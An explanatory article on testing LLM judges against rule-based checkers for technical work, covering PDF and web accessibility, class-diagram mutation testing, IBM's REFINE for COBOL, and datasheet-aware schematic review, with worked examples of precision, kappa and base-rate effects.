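# LLM Judges and Rule-Based Checkers: Finding Design Flaws in Generated Technical Work

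## Rule checks, LLM judges and how a judge is tested

An LLM judge is a large language model used to read a piece of technical work, or artefact, and report whether it is acceptable and what is wrong with it. The artefact may be a program, a class diagram, a circuit schematic, a formal mathematical statement or a set of orders for a patient. Increasingly, language models also produce the artefacts. People cannot read all of that output carefully, so they have another model read some of it.

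Engineers used rule-based checkers long before language models. These programs apply fixed rules and always return the same result for the same input. Examples include compilers, linters (which scan code for suspicious patterns), test suites and the electrical rule checks in circuit editors. They are fast and inexpensive to run, but they miss design flaws, which are defects in what an artefact means or does relative to its purpose and may break no written rule. LLM judges are mainly meant to catch these flaws. They also make mistakes of their own, some of them strange, so they need to be tested against answers obtained by other means, a process called meta-evaluation.

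Most of the research so far concerns software. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, with one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. Generated code is covered by 27 studies, code summaries (short descriptions of what a piece of code does) by eight, patches by five and tests by three. One or two studies each cover other items, such as requirements documents, translated code, commit messages and bug reports. Nearly all the material judged is text, and there was hardly any coverage of diagrams and interface mock-ups, which engineers use constantly. For code, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) calls the method "promising but fragile" because judges approximate human preferences on average, but their verdicts shift with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

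### What a rule can establish

Document accessibility illustrates the division of labour. Blind readers use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, but a screen reader cannot describe a picture unless the author has supplied a text description (alt text). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, has a rule called *Image has non-empty accessible name*, which requires every image to have either a non-empty description or a mark that it is decorative. A program can check this from the page's source code. A fail means that the page violates the accessibility requirement, but a pass means only that the requirement "needs further testing".

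A companion rule, W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive*, covers the further testing. It requires the description to serve an equivalent purpose to the image. One of its failing examples is the W3C logo with the description "ERCIM logo", which passes the first rule because the image has a description, even though it is wrong. A sales chart with an empty description also passes the first rule, because the empty text marks it as decoration, and a blind reader never learns that the chart exists.

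The presence rule misses the flaw because it checks only text in the file. Whether "ERCIM logo" is correct depends on what the picture shows and why it is on the page. A rule-writer can add patterns, such as a warning when the description is just a file name, but each pattern catches only flaws that someone anticipated.

The PDF Association's *Matterhorn Protocol* (2014) lists 136 ways to fail PDF/UA, the accessibility standard for PDF, along with the realistic way to detect each. Software alone can decide 87 of them, 47 usually need human judgment, and two have no specific test. *The Matterhorn Protocol 1.1* (2021) adds one condition. Many entries form pairs. For example, software can detect a missing document title or language declaration, but a person has to decide whether the title identifies the document and whether the declared language is correct. Software can also detect a figure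 with no description, but a person has to check the reading order.

Software covers almost two thirds of the ways to fail by that count, but earlier research on web pages estimated that automatic checkers detect only 25–30% of actual accessibility barriers. Passing many rules is therefore weak evidence that a document works for its reader.

### A test of judges on PDF files

Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, tested whether language models could take over some of the work that needs judgment. They chose 35 scholarly papers, five for each of seven criteria, and edited copies by hand in Adobe Acrobat Pro. Each paper ended up in up to four versions:

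- Passed: the document meets the criterion.
- Failed: it contains an error that the researchers put there, such as headings that jump from level one to level three and back to level two.
- Not Present: the feature is absent, as with alt text in a paper that has no alt text.
- Cannot Tell: the researchers withheld the information that a verdict would need.

Every document has fonts, colours and a reading order, so the Not Present version makes no sense for those three criteria, and the total came to 125 files. An accessibility specialist checked each file and its label with a screen reader. Five models then judged every file three times, with a checklist for the criterion in the prompt. The models date from February 2025 or earlier, so the scores are history, but the pattern of errors is still instructive. These are the shares of correct labels:

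| Criterion | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text quality | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Semantic tagging | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Reading order | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Table structure | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hyperlinks | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Colour contrast | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
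| Font readability | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

No model scored above 0.70 on the quality of alt text, but three seem to have judged existing descriptions very well, though on only ten documents. The test for this criterion used 20 files, five per label, and these three models scored exactly 0.50 in every run. Their precision and recall match those of a model that labels every Passed and Failed file correctly and calls all the others Failed. The errors that Kumar and colleagues describe fit this pattern. When a paper had no images, the models reported missing alt text as a violation. They also failed a paper when the researchers had held back its alt text. Claude 3.5 invented descriptions in 32% of the Cannot Tell cases and then assessed them.

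The two rates that matter most for any judge are the detection rate (also called recall or sensitivity), which is the share of flawed artefacts it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound artefacts it flags. With the criteria pooled, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each detected all 35 Failed files. On the 35 Passed files, Claude 3.5 withheld a pass about 3% of the time, Gemini 1.5 17% and GPT-4o 29%. Some of GPT-4o's false alarms concerned citation links, which it flagged as not descriptive enough, although experts accept them as normal in scholarly papers.

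GPT-4 Turbo has the best average in the table, but it missed 11% of the Failed files. It ranked first largely because it recognised 97% of the Cannot Tell cases, while Claude 3.5 recognised 43%. A publisher who always supplies complete files would rank Claude 3.5 higher. The samples are also so small that one file moves a criterion's score by five to seven points, and the researchers chose which faults to put in the Failed files.

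Kumar and colleagues also ran five rule-based checkers on 35 of the files. The comparison is qualitative, so it does not measure how much a judge adds to a checker. Two of the checkers, PAC 2024 and axesPDF, found every unembedded font, but all five failed to flag table headers that made no sense for the data beneath them. Acrobat Pro always returned "Needs Manual Check" for reading order. Deterministic tools can also repeat the same false alarm. PAC 2024 and axesPDF routinely failed documents because the spaces between words carried no tags, which makes no difference to a screen reader.

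### The forms a verdict takes, and how rules come in

The simplest judge returns pass or fail. Others return a score, so someone must choose a threshold for rejection. A judge may also compare two artefacts and name the better one, which is often easier than grading either alone, but both may still be bad. He et al. call judging one item point-wise, comparing two pair-wise and ranking more than two list-wise.

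An engineer usually wants a list of defects, with locations and preferably fixes. Such a list is harder to score than a pass-or-fail verdict because someone has to match each reported defect to a real one. The natural measure is precision, the share of reported defects that are real. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a judge that rejects a faulty schematic for a nonexistent defect gets full credit, even though it sends the engineer to the wrong component.

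When a rule-based checker is available, the usual arrangement is to run it first and give the LLM judge only the work that passes. Kumar and colleagues propose this for PDFs, with human experts reviewing cases where the checker and judge conflict or the judge's verdict is inconclusive. Another arrangement splits the work by question. In RUM, a system for reviewing software tests described in He and colleagues' review, rules check syntax and naming conventions while the model assesses readability and coverage.

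A checker and a judge can also each examine all the work. The designer then has to decide how to handle disagreements. Compared with using either one alone, rejecting work that either flags raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, while rejecting only work that both flag lowers both rates.

Another approach is to give the judge the checker's findings as evidence. He et al. describe judges that receive compiler output, linter warnings or test results. In one experiment by Findeis et al., giving a judge the ability to run code raised its agreement with the true answers from below 42% to about 72%. The danger is that the evidence may be wrong.

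Lastly, rules can overrule a judge. If a compiler rejects a program, a judge's favourable opinion should not reverse that. This follows from W3C's two outcomes, of which only a failure is conclusive. Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, gave rules a veto over a model's repairs to web pages. They counted a repair as valid only if a rule-based checker found fewer violations than before, a parser accepted the code and the page's structure stayed roughly the same. The veto blocks broken repairs but not false ones, because a repair that gives the W3C logo the description "ERCIM logo" can meet all three conditions. A veto based on a faulty rule can also reject good work. If PAC 2024 had a veto, it would reject usable documents because of untagged spaces.

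### What to score a judge against

Meta-evaluation needs a reference standard, a set of labels to treat as the truth. Expert opinion, execution and planted faults are the usual ones.

Expert ratings are the closest available measure of quality, but they are expensive. He et al. cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires. Expert-labelled datasets are therefore small, with 450 samples across three tasks in one study and 420 and 363 in two others. Experts also disagree about the same code, sometimes through error and sometimes because "readable" and "maintainable" have no agreed definition. He et al. object to collapsing such ratings into a single correct label. They also point to contradictory results on code summaries, where one group found that older text-similarity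 metrics tracked human opinion better than LLM judges did, and another found the reverse.

Execution means running the artefact and observing what it does. For programs, this takes little effort once a test suite exists, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. However, it works only for artefacts that can run, and a program that passes may still break on an input that no test covers. A judge that correctly rejects such a program is marked wrong when it is scored against the test results.

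Fault injection means planting a known defect in a sound artefact, so the tester already knows what the judge should find. The altered copy is called a mutant. The Failed files in the PDF benchmark are mutants, and so are the altered diagrams in a later test of judges on class diagrams. Planted faults tend to be ones that researchers can imagine, which are probably cleaner than those that generators produce. Also, if the supposedly sound original has a flaw that nobody noticed, a judge that reports it is marked as raising a false alarm.

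### When the rule checker is the answer key

That problem becomes severe when the reference is a rule-based checker. A judge is meant to find flaws the rules miss, but this scoring counts every such finding as an error.

Oyelayo and colleagues compared Kimi K2.5, a language model, with Axe-Core, a widely used rule-based checker for web pages. In one part of the study, they scored the model against Axe-Core's findings. For syntax violations, such as a missing image description, the model had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.47. They read the low precision as a sign that the model over-reports.

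The model may well over-report, but we can't tell from its precision against Axe-Core. The model flagged syntax violations in 91% of cases and Axe-Core in 45%. Even if the model had caught everything Axe-Core caught and all its further findings were real violations, its precision would have been at most 45/91, or 0.49, which is almost as low as the measured figure. A person would have to examine the extra findings to tell how many were real. Oyelayo and colleagues name the reliance on Axe-Core as the main threat to their measurements, since automatic checkers can reliably check only about 30–50% of the criteria in the web accessibility guidelines.

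The good scores have the same defect. The model's precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.84 on "semantic" violations measure its agreement with Axe-Core, a rule-based tool, though the study presents them as evidence of strong semantic understanding. The most common violation in that category was page content outside any landmark (a labelled region such as the navigation bar), which a program can detect from structure. Axe-Core could not have checked whether a description fits its picture.

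Another part of the study avoided this by scoring both systems against labels for whole pages: 331 pages with known violations and 331 corrected versions. The two performed almost equally. Axe-Core had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.93, and the model had 0.50 and 0.94. Their F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and recall, were 0.66 and 0.65. Both are slightly below the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every page, since on an evenly split set its precision would be 0.50 and its recall 1.00.

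The published figures imply that the model flagged about 94% of the corrected pages and Axe-Core about 89%. The corrected pages may still have contained violations, as Oyelayo and colleagues acknowledge, or both systems may flag almost any page. The page-level scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

For the model, chunking is also a cause. Long pages had to be split into chunks, and a page failed if the model found a violation in any chunk. If a judge raises a false alarm on 2% of chunks, and the errors are independent, a sound page of 20 chunks has about a one in three chance of failing. The PDF benchmark applied the same rule to documents, failing a document if any of its pages failed.

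### Why the share of flawed artefacts matters

Test sets in which half the artefacts are flawed are convenient, but flaws are often rarer in practice, which makes a judge's flags less likely to be correct. If 50 of 1,000 artefacts are flawed, a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% will flag about 45 flawed artefacts and 95 sound ones, so only about 32% of its flags will be correct.

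The judge flags 45 of the 50 flawed artefacts and passes the other 5, which are false acceptances. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound artefacts and passes the other 855. So only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, a precision of 32%, even though it is right about 90% of the flawed artefacts and 90% of the sound ones.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is (45 + 855)/1,000, or 90%. This figure is misleading because a judge that passed everything without reading it would score 95%.

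Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this kind of empty agreement. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "flawed". Here the judge flags 14% of artefacts and 5% are truly flawed, so chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.05 for joint flags plus 0.86 × 0.95 for joint passes, or 0.824. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.824)/(1 − 0.824), or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is what the judge that passes everything scores.

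Now let half of the 1,000 artefacts be flawed and leave the judge as it is.

| | 50 flawed | 500 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Flawed and passed | 5 | 50 |
| Sound and flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Sound and passed | 855 | 450 |
| Precision | 32% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Precision goes from 32% to 90% and kappa nearly doubles, with no change in the judge. Anyone who tests a judge on a balanced benchmark and then uses it where one artefact in twenty is flawed should expect a much larger share of its flags to be false alarms. The judge may still be worth having, because a reviewer who reads only the 140 flagged artefacts out of 1,000 finds 45 of the 50 flaws for about a seventh of the reading. But its raw output overstates the flaw rate, since it flags 14% of the artefacts when only 5% are flawed. One can correct this error once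 the judge's two rates are known.

Real judges fall in this range. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges at Meta, tested on 1,000 labelled items, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A detected 76% of the violations, with a false-alarm rate of 15% and a precision of 32%. Judge B detected 57%, with a false-alarm rate of 8% and a precision of 41%. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 compared with 0.85, and the higher F1.

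Collot and colleagues prefer A. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items that the judge passes. It is 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B, and it does not depend on the share of flawed items. It ranks judges in the same order as an older statistic, Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. When a judge compares two generators, J is the fraction of the true gap in their flaw rates that the judge will measure. If one generator produces 10 percentage points more flawed work than the other, a judge with a J of 0.6 will measure a gap of 6 points. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, against 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1.

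That argument is about comparing generators and applies only partly to finding flaws. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight. An engineer should not weigh them equally if a missed short circuit ruins a production run and a false alarm wastes five minutes. An engineer with no time to read flags may reasonably want judge B. Reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately lets each reader weigh the two errors for their own needs and their own share of flawed artefacts.

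Kappa is the hardest of these numbers to interpret, though studies of judges often report it. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answers are known, and that kappa can fall towards zero when flaws are rare, even if the judge finds most of them. Another objection, from He and colleagues, is that agreement statistics in general were developed for human raters, who are interchangeable and make random slips, while a language model's errors are systematic and will recur on the next artefact of the same kind.

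## Class diagrams checked against a written description

A judge with systematic errors will keep missing the same kinds of flaw, and a tester can find out which kinds by planting flaws in the work it judges. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) did this with domain class diagrams, which software engineers draw early in a project to agree on what a system must track.

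A domain class diagram has a box for each concept (a class), a list of properties inside the box (attributes) and lines between the boxes (relationships). Numbers at the ends of a line, known as multiplicities, state how many of one thing can go with another. Seibert (2026), in *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings*, gives an example from a medical laboratory, with classes for doctors, requisitions and tests. Each doctor can have any number of requisitions, and each requisition contains at least one test. Engineers often write such diagrams in PlantUML, a text format that a program turns into a picture. The rule about requisitions and tests takes one line:

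`Requisition "1" *-- "1..*" Test`

### How a valid diagram can be wrong

The PlantUML parser rejects lines with invalid syntax, but it does not check the diagram against the written description. It would therefore accept `1` in place of `1..*`. The diagram would then allow only one test per requisition, and software built from it could not store a second.

Generated class diagrams often parse but don't match the written description. *NOMAD* (Giannouris and Ananiadou, 2025) tested GPT-4o on eight modelling exercises, and all of its diagrams parsed. Compared with experts' diagrams, they scored an F1 of 0.82 on classes and 0.71 on attributes, but only 0.46 on relationships, where the type and direction also had to match. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026) reviewed 64 studies and found that successful parsing is one of the most common measures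 of quality. Checks of meaning mostly depend on experts, and the review lists only five studies under diagram evaluation.

Measuring tools such as SDMetrics can apply rules that go beyond syntax, finding unused classes and classes that depend on each other in a circle. Liang, Liang and Wang (2026), in *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, ran SDMetrics on diagrams that three language models had produced for three projects. Experts also reviewed the diagrams by hand for problems such as missing key classes. When asked to repair their diagrams, the models removed all the unused classes and circular dependencies but fixed only 85% of the problems with key classes and 46% of those with the links between classes.

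Rules can do better still when they have a correct diagram to compare against. Seibert describes a system by Singh, Boubekeur and Mussbacher that compares a student's diagram with the teacher's. It found 93% of the students' mistakes, and 79% of the mistakes it reported were real. But a new project has no correct diagram yet, and most descriptions allow several correct ones. In one of Giannouris and Ananiadou's exercises, the experts drew a separate class for each type of robot, while the generated diagram had one robot class with a list of permitted types. Either design is reasonable, but the scoring counted the second as an error.

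An LLM judge can instead work from the description, checking the model for what *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) calls completeness (everything true of the process is in the model) and validity (everything in the model is true).

### Planting one defect at a time

Programmers developed mutation testing to check whether a set of tests is any good. They make a small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and run the tests. The changed program, called a mutant, is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The kill ratio is the share of mutants killed. Delcourt and colleagues replace the tests with an LLM judge, so the kill ratio becomes the judge's detection rate for planted faults.

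The researchers started with 50 diagrams, each with a written description. University experts had made 45 of them, which averaged 54 classes, attributes and relationships per diagram, and the researchers added five simpler ones. They then defined 11 mutation operators that each plant one type of defect. Five operators pick an element at random and remove it, reverse it or add a stray link. The other six add a realistic class or attribute invented by a language model. The researchers applied every operator once to every diagram, except in three cases where the diagram had nothing suitable to change, and got 547 mutants. They left the descriptions unchanged.

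The judges were three models (gemma4:e4b, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.3-codex), each run with a basic prompt and a more detailed one. Each of the six configurations read every mutant alongside its description and listed the design issues it found, for a total of 3,282 judgments.

Someone then had to decide whether each list contained the planted defect. Delcourt and colleagues automated this step. Every operator writes a short note about what it did, such as "the class Library is missing". A small language model converts the note and each reported issue into vectors, long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two sentences have similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the sentences are unrelated. With *d* for the note, *i* for an issue and *E* for the conversion into a vector, the judge kills the mutant if

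max over all issues *i* of cos(*E*(*d*), *E*(*i*)) ≥ 0.55

so a single close match is enough. The researchers chose 0.55 by labelling 209 of gpt-5-mini's judgments by hand and looking for the threshold that agreed best with their labels. At that threshold the detector caught 95% of the real kills, and 86% of the kills it counted were real. It therefore counts about a tenth too many. If it did so throughout the experiment, an overall kill ratio of 82% would mean that the judges really found about 75% of the defects. The error could also differ between judges, since the other two models may word their issues differently from gpt-5-mini.

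### Missing elements and foreign ones

The published overall kill ratio is 82.4%. It varies a great deal with the type of defect:

| Planted defect | Kill ratio |
|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 62.3% |
| Class removed | 72.6% |
| Relationship removed | 72.8% |
| Relationship reversed | 76.3% |
| Plausible but unjustified class added | 76.5% |
| Plausible but unjustified attribute added | 77.2% |
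| Irrelevant relationship added | 77.5% |
| Technical class added, of a kind that belongs in the code | 86.6% |
| Technical attribute added | 92.6% |
| Class from another domain added | 95.8% |
| Attribute from another domain added | 97.8% |

The judges did worst on removed classes, attributes and relationships, and best on added elements from another domain. Much of that gap exists because the foreign elements are so out of place. Subtler additions of the same kind of element are a fairer comparison. Removals were still harder to notice than these, by 15 percentage points for attributes but only about four for classes and five for relationships.

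The mix of operators affects the overall figure too. Seven of the 11 add something and only three remove something. Without the two operators that add foreign elements, the ratios average 77%. Delcourt and colleagues suggest treating those two as a basic check and reporting them separately.

LLM judges have the same weakness with other material. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges transcripts of medical consultations with notes about them, some intact and some with one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact version 79–94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50–63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the model to check. They also cite an earlier study in which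 physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may not share the problem.

*AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice deleted text, found that deletions are harder to notice when there are fewer of them. One missing attribute in a diagram of 54 elements should therefore be close to the hardest case.

How a judge works through the material makes a large difference to how many problems it finds. At Huawei, Ahmed, Song and colleagues (*MCeT*, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 76 sequence diagrams, which show the messages that people and parts of a system send each other. Experienced engineers had already listed the diagrams' problems. When given the whole diagram and all the requirements at once, the model found 34% of the engineers' issues. Checking the diagram message by message was no better, at 32%, probably because a missing message never comes up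 for checking. Looking for each requirement in the diagram, one at a time, raised the figure to 59%. It also raised precision to 0.86, from 0.58 for the single check.

Ahmed and colleagues then combined all three methods and had the model discard any issue that contradicted a requirement it had already found to be satisfied. This version found 65% of the engineers' issues with a precision of 0.81. The discarding step removed 211 false issues but also 158 real ones, so they recommend leaving it out for safety-critical systems.

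A detailed marking scheme has a similar effect, because it lists every element the diagram should contain. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), six open models graded 92 students' class diagrams on 40 criteria, such as whether the diagram had a class for a charging station. They agreed with teaching assistants on 97.5% of the verdicts about classes, 84.7% of those about relationships and 82.7% of those about multiplicities. Most of the models were harsher than the assistants. But a teacher had to write the scheme for that exercise, and Delcourt and colleagues' judges had no comparable scheme.

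### Precision on unaltered diagrams

The kill ratio measures only whether the planted defect appears on the judge's list. To find out what else the judges listed, Delcourt and colleagues ran the six configurations on ten of the original diagrams, five simple and five from the expert collection. The judges reported 428 issues. Two of four annotators trained in modelling reviewed each list and marked every issue as valid, invalid or uncertain. Another annotator settled the disagreements and uncertain cases.

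| Model | Kill ratio on mutants | Precision on unaltered diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |

The kill ratio of gpt-5-mini is as good as that of gpt-5.3-codex, but almost two thirds of the issues gpt-5-mini reported on the unaltered diagrams were wrong, which makes it nearly as unreliable as gemma4:e4b. An engineer using it would spend most of the time dismissing false reports.

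Delcourt and colleagues point out that a judge that reports many issues is more likely to hit the planted one. If each unfounded issue had a 5% chance of matching the planted defect by luck, a judge that listed three of them would have a 14% chance of killing the mutant, and one that listed 11 would have a 43% chance. The judges listed an average of three issues on the simple diagrams and 11 on the others. Wrong issues don't lower a judge's score. A judge that reported every element of a diagram as wrong and everything in the description as missing would kill every mutant.

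Comparing the judge's lists of issues for the original and the mutant, as paired fault injection does, would remove some of this advantage, because issues already listed for the original would no longer count.

Precision can mislead in the opposite direction because it covers only the issues a judge reports. A judge that mentions one obvious flaw and misses ten others gets 100%.

The precision figures also depend on human opinions, which often differed. The annotators gave the same label to 65% of the issues, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32. Alpha has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two raters and cases where each rater sees only part of the material. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The observed disagreement was 35%, so an alpha of 0.32 implies that chance alone would have produced about 51%. People who knew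 the subject therefore agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a criticism was fair, and one person's decision settled at least 150 of the 428 issues.

Delcourt and colleagues asked whether mutation testing could replace this slow manual work. Both methods ranked the three models in the same order and scored the detailed prompt higher, with a kill ratio of 87.0% and a precision of 48.6%, against 77.7% and 26.9% for the basic prompt. Across the six configurations, the correlation between kill ratio and precision was 0.624, which they call moderate to strong. With only six points, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The two methods also agreed on which configuration was better in 11 of the 15 pairs, but two unrelated rankings of six items would agree on at least that many about 14% of the time.

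I would trust the method more for finding blind spots than for choosing a judge.

A developer who sees a low ratio on removed attributes knows what to fix in the prompt, and measuring the ratio requires no annotators. But each mutant has a single defect, while real diagrams often have several that interact. The largest diagram also had only 114 elements. Some planted defects may improve the diagram, such as the removal of a class that was superfluous in the original. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants from their pilot runs and judged 10 to be hardly worse than the originals.

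*Mubric* (2026) describes a way to make planted faults more realistic. A language model compares pairs of responses to the same task, is told which one is preferred, and lists the defects in the worse one. It then groups recurring defects into mutation operators. The operators therefore come from mistakes models have really made, provided the language model identifies those mistakes correctly.

### Ranking judges at IBM

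*Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes REFINE, IBM's system for choosing judges of work on COBOL, an old programming language that many large companies still depend on. REFINE tests whether judges can rank work by quality, without asking them to list issues. Each test item consists of a good, a medium and a poor version of the same piece of work. The judge gives each version a score from 1 to 7, and its alignment score is the share of the three pairs that it puts in the right order, averaged over all items.

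Ties count as failures. A judge that scores the versions 6, 6 and 3 gets two of the three pairs right, or 0.67, and a judge that gives every version a 5 gets 0. A judge that picked scores at random would get about 0.43.

Fandina and colleagues made the poorer versions in a different way for each task:

- For translations from COBOL to Java, they used three Llama models of decreasing size, so the errors are ones that models make naturally.
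- For summaries of COBOL programs, they copied the first 70% of a good summary for the medium version and 40% for the poor one. A model then continued the text with a bias towards less likely words.
- For COBOL programs written from instructions, a model put two errors into a real program to make the medium version, then changed half of the names to make the poor one.

Other LLM evaluators scored all the versions, and the researchers discarded any item whose scores did not follow the intended order. This left 174 of 241 translations, 147 of 285 summaries and 234 of 300 programs.

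Fandina and colleagues tested 12 judges, using six models with two prompts each. The smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, failed on all three tasks. A DeepSeek model specialised in code did unexpectedly badly on summaries and translations. On the written programs, the other models all scored high, and their scores were too close together to distinguish them. For summaries, the researchers made the test harder for the best three judges by copying more of the good summary into the worse versions, and all three scores fell. After they rewrote the prompts based on the failures, two of the judges improved, but this was measured on the same items that had guided the rewriting.

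REFINE helped IBM find judges with alignment above 0.9 on some tasks where earlier judges had been below 0.7. IBM's model-training teams now use these judges when deciding whether to release a model.

This method avoids the main weakness of the kill ratio, because a judge gains nothing by listing many complaints. But a judge can rank the versions correctly without finding the defect. In the published example, the medium summary digresses into ungrammatical remarks about COBOL, so a judge could mark it down for its English without reading the program. The errors in the written programs include misspelled commands and missing end statements, which a compiler would normally catch. Kill ratios for separate operators also show which types of flaw a judge misses, which a single alignment score does not.

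The filtering could also have favoured two of the candidate judges. For summaries, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium decided which items to keep, and both were among the three best judges. They had different prompts and a finer scale when filtering, but the test still excluded items on which their combined scores contradicted the intended order. In a later paper, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) themselves warn of a "circular evaluation loop" when organisations rely on judges that nobody has validated.

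Even perfect alignment does not determine where to set the pass mark. A judge that scores the good, medium and poor versions 7, 6 and 5 ranks them correctly, but with a pass mark of 5 it would accept all three.

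## Circuit boards and mechanical parts

The judges in the class-diagram tests had one written description to read, but a model judging a circuit board needs the manufacturer's datasheet for every component, and a single datasheet can run to hundreds of pages. Mistakes also cost more, because an engineer who finds a wiring error after manufacture usually has to correct the design and order a new batch of boards, a process called a respin. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) cites industry figures of 2.9 respins per project on average, at about $44,000 each.

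### What the rule checks cover

A board starts as a schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between their pins. Schematic editors include an electrical rule check (ERC), which looks for unconnected pins, connections shorted together and conflicts of direction, such as two outputs driving the same wire. Once the engineer has laid out the copper, a design rule check (DRC) tests the geometry, including the width of the tracks, the gaps between them and the sizes of the drilled holes.

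Neither check uses the datasheets. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a microcontroller's reset pin. ERC can confirm that the pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit the datasheet calls for. A 3.3-volt signal feeding a 1.8-volt input also counts as a valid connection, though it can destroy the component. Simulation catches some of these errors, but an engineer must first model the components and specify the inputs.

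*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much ERC misses. The system generates schematics and checks them with five layers of rules, of which ERC is the first. A language model writes the other rules by reading each component's datasheet, assigning every pin one of 32 roles and filling in rule templates. An ordinary program then does the checking. ERC alone passed 98.3% of the designs for easy tasks, while all five layers together passed 88.1%. On the harder tasks the figures were 84.9% and 72.4%. Roughly one generated design in nine therefore passed ERC but broke another rule.

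Zou and colleagues also tested the checker. Without seeing its verdicts, a senior engineer labelled 300 designs, half of which the checker had passed. The engineer rejected 6.7% of the designs that the checker had passed and accepted 2.7% of those it had failed, giving a kappa of 0.91. ERC caused three quarters of the wrongful failures. Rules can therefore cover much of what datasheets require, if a person or a model first turns the datasheets into rules.

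### How DRCY reviews a schematic

DRCY skips that step and has language models compare the schematic with the datasheets. It is a product of AllSpice, which hosts hardware design files, and it runs automatically when an engineer submits a schematic for review.

The system first extracts the components, pins and connections from the design file as structured text. One model then sorts the components on each page into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator with the resistors and capacitors that support it. Dumont and colleagues say that judging a whole page at once would overload the model.

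Next, DRCY looks up each part number in component libraries and downloads the datasheet. A model picks out the useful pages, and another condenses them into a summary of pin functions, limits and recommended circuits. A critic model scores the summary out of 10. Pin coverage counts for 40% of the score, completeness of features for 25%, application information for 20% and typical circuits for 15%. If the score is too low, DRCY tries another source, up to five attempts in total, and keeps the best summary.

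Several copies of a reviewing model then examine each group independently, using the schematic, the datasheet summaries and a checklist, and give a verdict on every pin. A consensus model merges their reports. It gives more weight to findings that several reviews share, checks findings from only one review against the schematic and datasheet summaries, and re-examines contradictions. A final model combines findings with a common cause, so that a swapped pair of pins produces one comment instead of several. The comments appear on the schematic with links to the datasheets.

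It matters a lot how findings that appear in only one review are handled. Suppose each review independently has a 60% chance of reporting a certain real flaw and a 20% chance of reporting a certain false one. If every finding from three reviews is kept, the real flaw is included 94% of the time and the false one 49%. Keeping only findings that appear in at least two reviews lowers these rates to 65% and 10%. DRCY's consensus model is meant to do better than either rule by checking the evidence again.

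The reviews are not fully independent, because they are all based on the same datasheet summary. If the summary has the wrong voltage limit, every review will probably repeat the error, and so will the consensus model. The critic may not prevent this, since its four criteria mostly check whether the information is present, and a complete summary can still contain a wrong number.

### What is known about DRCY's accuracy

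Four people at AllSpice wrote the DRCY paper. They report that several Fortune 500 companies, an autonomous-vehicle company and a space company use the system, and that it reviews a typical ten-page schematic in under 20 minutes. They publish no detection or false-alarm rates.

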